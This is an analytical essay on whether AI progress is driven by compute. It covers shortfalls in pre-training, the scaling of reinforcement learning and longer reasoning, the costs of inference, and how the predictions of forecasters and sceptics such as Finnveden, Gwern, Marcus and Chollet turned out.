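OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Its price per token is also 20% lower, which suggests greater efficiency more than greater size. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks. A high ECI score therefore does not settle the sufficiency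 claim.

### How far each episode should move a forecaster

The table gives rough likelihood ratios for a shortfall. These are judgments, and each assumes that the forecaster already knows about the earlier events.

| Episode | Ratio when it happened | Ratio with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports on Orion and its rivals, late 2024 | 2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.3 | 1 |
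| Gemini 3, November 2025 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sutskever's interview, November 2025 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

GPT-4.5 gets a low ratio because it was Orion, so anyone who believed the press reports already expected it to disappoint. GPT-5's ratio drops to 1 because OpenAI had good reasons to choose a smaller training run whether or not there was a shortfall. The 2026 models are only modest evidence against a shortfall, because attributing their gains to scale relies on inference from chip counts, prices and leaks.

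A forecaster who gave a shortfall a 20% chance in October 2024 should have raised it to about 46% after GPT-5. With the hindsight ratios, the same forecaster should now be at about 17%. Someone who also started at 20% but treated the four discouraging events as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have reached 80% by the end of 2025.

After GPT-4.5, forecasters should have expected noticeably less from each extra dollar of pre-training, and the later models give them little reason to raise their expectations again. To justify doing so, they would need to know what the training runs behind Mythos Preview and Astra cost, and how well the same methods would have worked on a smaller model.

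## Do gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning support the same view?

OpenAI surpassed GPT-4.5 with smaller models by using compute for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to reason better, and by having the finished model use more compute on every answer. Both uses could support the compute-driven view, but its quantitative evidence came from scaling laws that described only pre-training.

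### How a model learns to reason

RL starts from a pre-trained model, which developers often train first on examples of written-out reasoning. They then give the model problems whose answers a program can check. In the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model attempted each maths problem 16 times and could write about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each solution.

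In the simplest version, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 and the failures −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An untrained network would almost always fail, so RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

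Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, but the model can still use more compute by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Generating ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much compute. Someone who draws ten times as many independent attempts as someone else, and can recognise the best one, will get the better result 10 times out of 11. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this rate of improvement to judge whether AI agents use extra compute well.

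Separating the gains from training and longer reasoning requires comparing models that write equally long answers. Toby Ord did this with two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and its probable descendant, 3.7. At the same length, 3.7 was only slightly better, but it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which brought a much larger gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the source of Ord's data, instead attributes about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. It measures the effect of training by switching off 3.7's extended thinking. Even then, 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.6, so the half attributed to training includes some gain from extra inference.

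### What the tenfold saving measures

Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning techniques cut the necessary pre-training about tenfold comes from the same analysis. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models against their pre-training compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to equal o1.

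Across three maths and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with 10 as a central figure. They depend on how long the reasoning model thinks and on guesses about which ordinary model it came from. The benchmarks also favour reasoning models, because a program can easily check the answers. When Epoch AI looked at a wider range of tests, about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken.

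Reasoning training counts as software progress because it lets models reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that it probably added less than 20% to the original models' training compute, so o1's jump over GPT-4o is evidence that a new method can matter more than a bigger training run. But developers can also increase the compute used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used about ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, and the resulting gain is partly due to compute. Progress since o1 therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to either software or compute.

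Longer reasoning also offsets part of the saving in training compute, because each answer takes more compute to produce. Suppose a developer cuts pre-training compute tenfold and, following Chinchilla's rule, makes the model about 3.2 times smaller. Each token then takes 3.2 times less compute, but if the model writes 30 times as many tokens, each answer takes about nine times as much compute as before.

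### Ord's reading of OpenAI's curves

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two graphs of its scores on AIME, the American maths competition. One showed the effect of more reinforcement learning and the other of longer thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the slopes of the two graphs. He also added a third graph from the launch of o3, based on a different version of the test.

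| What OpenAI scaled up | Increase in compute | Score | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| RL, o1 | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| RL, o1 and o3 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

A tenfold increase in RL adds about 16.5 points, while a tenfold increase in inference adds about 30. Matching the RL gain through longer thinking therefore takes 10^(16.5/30), or about 3.5, times as much inference. Ord treats the RL gain as exactly half the inference gain, which gives √10, or roughly 3. Under this rule, 10,000 times as much RL adds only as many points as 100 times as much inference.

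The result hardly changes if we use the log-odds of a correct answer instead of percentages, which could mislead here because the last few points on a test may be harder to gain than the middle ones. With log-odds, the RL slope is 49% of the inference slope in the o1 graphs and 55% in the o3 graph.

Ord's other checks are weaker. He notes that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, as his rule predicts for ten times as much RL compute. However, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer base model, in which case RL explains only part of the gain. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on coding and science tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute.

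RL may scale poorly because each attempt gives the model little to learn from. Pre-training corrects the model on every token, while in RL the model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning and receive only a single right-or-wrong score. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

### Why early gains from RL were cheap

At first, developers could improve models by scaling up RL without adding much to total compute, because they had used so little RL. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by only 9%. The table extends the calculation.

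| RL compute as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A chart from xAI suggested that the figure had reached about 100% for Grok 4 by July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and predicted perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before further RL scaling became expensive.

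He may be too pessimistic about what developers will pay for. Suppose RL and pre-training each cost one unit. Ten times as much RL would add a one-time cost of nine units, while using three times as many tokens would add twice the current cost of running the model for customers. RL is therefore cheaper if running the model costs more than 4.5 units over its lifetime, which is plausible for a widely used model. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost another 90 units, so it would be cheaper only if running the model cost more than 45 units, which will be true of few models.

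Ord also estimates how much RL compute would have to grow to match the gain from one GPT generation, meaning a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Earlier research suggested that this gain is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference, which his rule converts into a millionfold increase in RL. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres of the original size. The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent in his rule. If RL needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as inference, rather than twice as many, the required increase would be about 30,000-fold, which is still far out of reach.

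He estimates that developers had already scaled RL up a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. If his conversion is right, they gained roughly a GPT generation's worth of progress and can't do so again for a similar increase in cost. This supports the compute-driven view of the recent past but counts against the continuation claim.

### Published experiments show steeper curves with ceilings

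Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales on maths problems. They fitted this curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after *C* units of RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve. For the best recipe, *B* was about 2. Increasing compute ninefold, from a third of *C*_mid to three times *C*_mid, therefore takes the model from 10% of its possible gain to 90%. A further tenfold increase adds less than a tenth of the possible gain.

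In OpenAI's graphs, performance climbed more gently and kept climbing over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. One reason for the difference may be that Khatri's group trained a fixed model on a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI could change both between o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses Khatri's experiments against Ord, because performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with a standard one. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's graphs would make tenfold more RL worth about as much as tenfold more inference. Khatri's experiments used far less compute than o1, so they show only that the slope can vary, and Ord's ratio may describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 better than RL in general.

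The ceilings also vary. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised one recipe's estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it, although they slowed early progress. A larger model outperformed the main 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. A ceiling in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that RL as a whole is about to stop working, but it does mean that adding compute to the same recipe eventually achieves little.

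Forecasts within a single run have been accurate over short distances. Khatri's group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000, though that is only one doubling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also extended their runs to nearly twice the fitted compute. They compared a curve that levels off with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the two were almost indistinguishable in the fitted range. Beyond that range, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on coding problems levelled off. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

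In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Errors on maths problems fell as a power of RL compute, and a curve fitted to results from the smaller models predicted how quickly the largest would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The gains hardly carried over to code or science questions, and the larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles. Developers may be able to fix this by training on more subjects, but progress would then depend on finding suitable problems as well as on compute.

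The longest successful extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and predicted how well they would perform if trained with up to 100 times more compute. Raw scores were too erratic to forecast, so the researchers had pairs of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and used the results to calculate a version of chess's Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage wins about 80% of the time. But the researchers argue that not every environment will follow such a law, which limits what the result implies for language models.

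### RL depends on what pre-training supplies

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes one prominent account, in which RL mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do occasionally. If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. RL might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 60%. The developer then uses compute once, in training, instead of running dozens of attempts for each question. If this were all RL did, new abilities would have to come from pre-training.

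The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues often found that a model trained with RL did better on its first attempt at a maths problem, while the base model solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL raised success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They show that RL could produce both gains by making rare but useful strategies more common, without creating new ones.

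Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess so that they could control both pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL). They pre-trained models on human games, then applied RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the models already preferred, but on hard ones it also brought out correct moves that they had almost never played. Models with a lower loss after pre-training scored higher after RL, and models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in maths.

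These results suggest that a larger pre-training run can both produce a better starting model and make later RL more productive. For the smallest chess model tested this way, the best share of the budget to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Developers could therefore have shifted money to RL after 2024 while still thinking that pre-training worked. But the chess models had at most a billion parameters, so the best split for a leading model could be very different.

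### Do the higher inference costs last?

Ord argues that a company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If most of the gain from reasoning requires 30 times as many tokens, every answer costs 30 times as much, however many customers there are. Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer outputs, but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability soon falls.

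Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls 5× to 10× a year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million tokens for the same score. Each of those tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. This is a rate of about 5× a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

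*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, quotes a lower estimate from Gundlach and colleagues of about 3× a year. That estimate covers only algorithmic efficiency in open models and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The table shows how long each rate would take to cancel a 30-fold rise in cost.

| Fall in the cost of a fixed capability | Time to cancel a 30-fold increase |
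|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.1 years |
| 5× a year | 2.1 years |
| 10× a year | 1.5 years |

Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to perform better on benchmarks than in other settings. The burden on any particular task still looks temporary.

The cost of the best available performance, however, does not fall if the newest capability takes ten times as many tokens each year while the cost per token of useful work falls tenfold. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives a small example of both trends. Meta penalised its model for thinking too long, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. With further training, its answers grew longer again and its scores improved. So Epoch AI is probably right about how quickly a new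 ability becomes affordable, while Ord's argument matters more for whether progress at the frontier will continue.

### Did reasoning models confirm the view or rescue it?

How much reasoning models support the scaling view depends on what else its supporters would have accepted as confirmation when pre-training slowed down. Suppose they would have claimed success if any of five new uses of compute had worked, and each had a 30% chance of working even if the view were false. If the five were independent, the chance of at least one working would be 83%. Even if the view made a success certain, the likelihood ratio in its favor would be only 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2. If supporters had named this one use in advance, the ratio could be as high as 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

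Sutton has the best-known claim to credit. In 2019 he named search and learning as the two general methods that can keep using more computation, and reasoning models use more compute for something like both. Because he named two routes instead of five, the same calculation allows a ratio of about 2. But he gave no date or rate of improvement.

Other researchers made narrower but more precise claims. As Zheng and colleagues recount, Andy Jones found in 2021 that the strength of board-game programs rose predictably with training compute. Ord cites Jones's work and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson for his estimate of how much inference compute can replace training compute. All three researchers were writing before o1 and treated inference as something a developer could scale. They deserve credit for expecting the trade-off, but they did not predict that RL would make long reasoning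 so useful in language models.

These gains give much less support to the strong scaling hypothesis as Gwern stated it in 2020. It held that enlarging a suitable network and giving it enough varied data would be sufficient, but o1 improved on GPT-4o through a new kind of training. Jack Clark's broader definition of scaling included compute used after training, but he gave it after o1 had shown that using compute this way worked. Amodei said in 2026 that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, but a later summary counts as evidence of a successful prediction only if the original document made that prediction.

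A forecaster who gave Sutton's broader claim a 50% chance before o1 could reasonably have raised that to about 67% afterward. One who had expected gains only from larger pre-training runs should have kept the same confidence in gains from pre-training and made a separate estimate for RL and inference.

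## Whose predictions about scaling came true?

Sutton's 2019 essay is too vague to check precisely, but other people made forecasts with numbers and dates. Some calculated a model's future score from its training compute, while others extended a trend over time or asked experts. Only forecasts calculated from compute test the compute-driven view directly, because a trend over time can continue due to better algorithms or data, and an expert can be right about AI without having a view on compute.

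### Scores calculated from compute

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020), published a few months after GPT-3 came out, projected how well larger versions would do on the same benchmarks. OpenAI had published results for eight model sizes. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant the best score he thought possible. He fitted curves for how the scores rose as loss fell, then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for each loss. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least a thousand times more compute. He thought developers would probably reach them with 100,000 to a million times more if they only enlarged the same design.

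The first check came in 2022 with Google's PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* reports that the model's average score was right on his trend. PaLM did better than predicted on SuperGLUE and worse on answering factual questions, resolving pronouns and finishing passages. Finnveden warned against reading much into the average because his weighting of the tests was arbitrary.

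He also pointed out that a result on the trend line might be a disappointment, since his forecast didn't account for two years of better algorithms. If methods improved threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, those two years would have helped about as much as PaLM's extra compute, and PaLM should have been well above the line. But Google trained PaLM by Kaplan's rule, just before the Chinchilla study appeared, so it may have missed much of that improvement.

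When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its average score was again on trend. It beat the forecast on school science questions and fell short on questions about pronouns and on reading passages that require arithmetic. But OpenAI had reported results for only four of the more than 20 tests, and models had nearly solved some of those. Developers had moved on to harder benchmarks, so most of Finnveden's longer-range forecast will probably never be properly tested.

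Another forecaster used scaling laws to make predictions about GPT-4 a month before its release. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* (2023) compares those predictions with the outcomes. The forecaster had expected GPT-4 to score 79.4% on MMLU, and it scored 86.4%. He reported an error of 8.1%, which is the 7-point gap divided by the true score. A commenter objected that he had predicted about 50% too many wrong answers, 20.6% instead of 13.6%.

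Both figures are correct, but neither accounts for GPT-3's score of 43.9%. Measured from that baseline, the forecast predicted 84% of GPT-4's improvement in percentage points, or 76% in log-odds. I think that is a good forecast for a model that used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Part of the error came from the writer's assumption of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. With the larger figure, the published Chinchilla formula gives a predicted loss about 0.03 lower. On the writer's own line between loss and MMLU, that adds roughly 10 points, so the forecast would have been around 90%, slightly too high instead of too low. This is only approximate because his losses are rounded. An outsider's forecast may therefore be nearly right because two mistakes partly cancel.

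Extrapolating from small models can also produce badly wrong forecasts. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if the existing trend with size continued. The next year, a Google model with 540 billion parameters scored 50.3%. Google had given it extra training on mathematical text, and it wrote out its reasoning, tried each problem many times and gave the most common answer. PaLM, which is the same size, had scored about 9% without those changes. The forecast was far too pessimistic, but the result gives little support to the compute-driven view, because most of the gain came from those changes rather than from size.

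### Does compute predict better than the calendar?

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts from compute with forecasts from release dates. They sorted 38 models by date into four groups and predicted each group after the first from curves fitted to all the earlier groups. Developers often train small models on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted for this with a correction from a 2024 study by David Owen, which counts only the minimum compute that would have reached the same loss.

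The table gives the typical error in forecasting the best models' scores, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. Some forecasts predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating based on people's votes between two models' answers or a single score combining the other benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
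|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate forecast used only the release date. We should expect this if better methods contributed a large share of progress, since the date reflects improvements in both compute and methods. But few models were the best at their release, so these errors are noisy. When Pimpale and colleagues looked at all the models, including weaker ones, compute predicted scores with an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for the date, because models released on the same day can differ in size.

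These errors also depend on how far ahead one forecasts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* found forecasts useful up to about a hundredfold increase in compute. It repeatedly refitted its curve to include models trained with more compute. The error usually fell and then levelled off, so beyond some point even data from models close to the target barely improved the forecast.

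Pimpale and colleagues had to base their own forecasts on dates, because most leading developers had stopped publishing training compute. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The best reported scores at the end of 2025 were about 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they hadn't allowed for models that reason for longer, but only the Cybench forecast turned out to be too low.

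Daniel Kokotajlo has written two detailed scenarios that people have checked. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* calls its predictions "generally very impressive" and its overall pace accurate. The predictions for later years were less accurate. The evaluator scored many items by intuition, with an occasional quick search, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later became Kokotajlo's co-author.

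Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. When the AI Futures Project graded its scenario in early 2026, it found that the measures it could quantify had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts two years after its start would take about three years. The slower pace doesn't tell us much about returns to compute, because the scenario's dramatic later events depend mainly on AI speeding up its own research.

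### Expert panels usually expected too little

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. On MATH, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt (2023) recalls in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* that both results were in the far upper tail of what the forecasters had thought possible. He and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, and he began publishing his own forecasts.

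One of these misses was partly due to the forecasting website, which limited how wide a forecast could be, as one of the forecasters explains in a comment on *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). He gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Another commenter notes that when the panel made its forecasts, the only MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without written-out reasoning or voting among several answers. The forecasters therefore had no trend that included these methods, which produced the jump.

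The forecasters expected too much progress on one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, which measures whether image classifiers resist tiny changes designed to fool them. So they did not underestimate progress in every area of machine learning.

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute later reported how much probability each group had given to four results that occurred by mid-2025.

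| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had expected the gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Averaged over the four questions, the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did. The four errors aren't independent, though, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four questions.

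By 2025 forecasters were doing better, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. The forecasts for FrontierMath, OSWorld and Cybench were all too low, but even the errors on OSWorld and Cybench were much smaller than the miss on MATH.

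*2025 in AI predictions*, which collects claims that people had made about the same year, finds that most erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. Elon Musk, for example, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. The writer suspects a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen next year rarely publish a striking prediction about it. Believers in scaling would look reckless if we judged them by such claims, but far-sighted if we compared them with Steinhardt's panel. The panel's record is better evidence of what informed people expected, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

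### Gwern's record two years after GPT-3

In May 2022, Gwern wrote a long list of expectations for the next two years, and he later added notes on how they turned out. His *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* also links to a third party's evaluation from October 2024, which readers can compare with his notes.

| What Gwern expected in 2022 | His later note |
|---|---|
| The big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. | Wrong, and the most important mistake |
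| The largest vision models would resist adversarial images without special research. | Not yet proven, as researchers moved to small models |
| Models would keep learning new things without forgetting old ones if they trained continuously. | Strongly supported by research but not yet used in practice |
| Neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data. | Largely true |
| Simpler networks might replace attention, the mechanism at the centre of a transformer. | Still plausible, but these networks remain worse |
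| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, might or might not generalise remarkably. | Unknown, because the company dropped the research |
| At least one development would take everyone by surprise. | ChatGPT |

Gwern's first mistake was expecting startups to produce the most striking applications while large companies kept their models in the background. He doesn't feel bad about it, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. That seems fair, and the mistake was about how companies would behave, not what compute could do.

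The prediction that vulnerability to adversarial images will disappear when models get large enough is a much better test of scaling. The strong scaling hypothesis implies this kind of claim, and many researchers doubted it. The prediction hadn't come true by 2025. Gwern blames the shift to small models, and he may be right that nobody ran the experiment, but a sceptic who gave the same excuse for a failed prediction would probably get less sympathy.

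He added no note to one clear failure, his prediction of "no major progress in self-driving cars". He reasoned that the best models would be too big to run in a car and that the safety requirements were extreme. By mid-2024, Waymo was providing tens of thousands of paid driverless rides a week. His general predictions of better code assistants and of video and music generation have held up well.

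Several predictions on the list could hardly have turned out wrong. He expected a surprise, and nearly any two years in AI would have contained one. He said that Gato's successor might or might not be remarkable. He also allowed that scaling might "finally disappoint", and that a recession or an invasion of Taiwan might hold it back. These qualifications are sensible, but they don't count as successful predictions. His central claim, that the scaling curves would keep holding, was riskier, and GPT-4 supported it less than a year later.

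Gwern complains that half a year after GPT-3, people who had dismissed it were saying they had expected it. People who were right are also tempted to overstate their foresight, because once a trend has continued for a few years, anyone can find a graph that would have predicted it. In 2022, Gwern at least committed to some graphs in advance.

### Marcus, LeCun and the walls that moved

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) quotes the article's two main arguments, that the tests researchers used to track progress from scaling didn't measure genuine comprehension, and that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law did. Sam Altman and the AI researcher Yann LeCun mocked the article.

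If Marcus's title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong, since GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than GPT-3. His arguments were more careful. He warned that scaling laws might stop holding but didn't say when or by how much, so his warning was compatible with GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and almost anything since. In 2025 he cited larger models' weak results as confirmation. The returns to larger pre-training runs did look poor by then, but that was nearly three years and several large improvements after his warning.

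His predictions for 2024 were more specific. They included seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, a price war, no robust solution to hallucinations (confident false statements) and no massive advance, by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He says all seven came true. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, so he was right about the massive advance by his own definition. But it did release o1, a large improvement on GPT-4o. If he had predicted that no model would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, people could have argued about a measurement rather than about what counts as disappointing.

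His forecast from February 2025 has been less accurate so far. He doubted that longer reasoning would rescue generative AI, described the leading companies as "making mild improvements", and expected a major correction, possibly soon. The best models improved at a steady rate through September 2026, and spending on AI kept growing. He also argued that reasoning worked mainly in maths and coding, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning barely helps with creative writing supports a milder version of that claim.

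His complaint about reliability has held up better. Grok 3 used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, yet he listed basic errors it made, including inventing an earthquake and failing to label the parts of a bicycle. Models have since improved a lot, but even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for real work. The slogan he was attacking, "scale is all you need", has also held up poorly. In 2022 the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas declared "The Game is Over!" and said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. Since then, developers have needed a new kind of training as well as more of the old kind.

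LeCun dismissed the idea of a wall in 2022, but he was already sceptical about language models. In a podcast that January he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. Chatbots could answer that question within about a year. His example was about what a model could learn from text, and on that point he was wrong, though he can reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding physics. His larger claim, that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, hasn't been tested yet. The French outlet Alliancy (2026) reports that he still held it in September 2026.

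Sutton's prediction that systems learning from experience will overtake language models is even harder to judge. He set no date, and most developers now train language models with reinforcement learning. If that leads to general human-level AI, he and Patel could both claim to have been right. To settle their dispute, someone would have to build a system that learns from experience without first imitating human text and show that it outperforms language models.

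### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made his scepticism unusually easy to test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so high scores on familiar tasks don't demonstrate it. He published the paper with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

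The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, introduced harder puzzles in 2025. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal of each game, and people can solve all of them.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of o3 | 75.7% |
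| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of o3, with 172 times as much inference compute | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best public systems at launch | Below 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
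| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, setup with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

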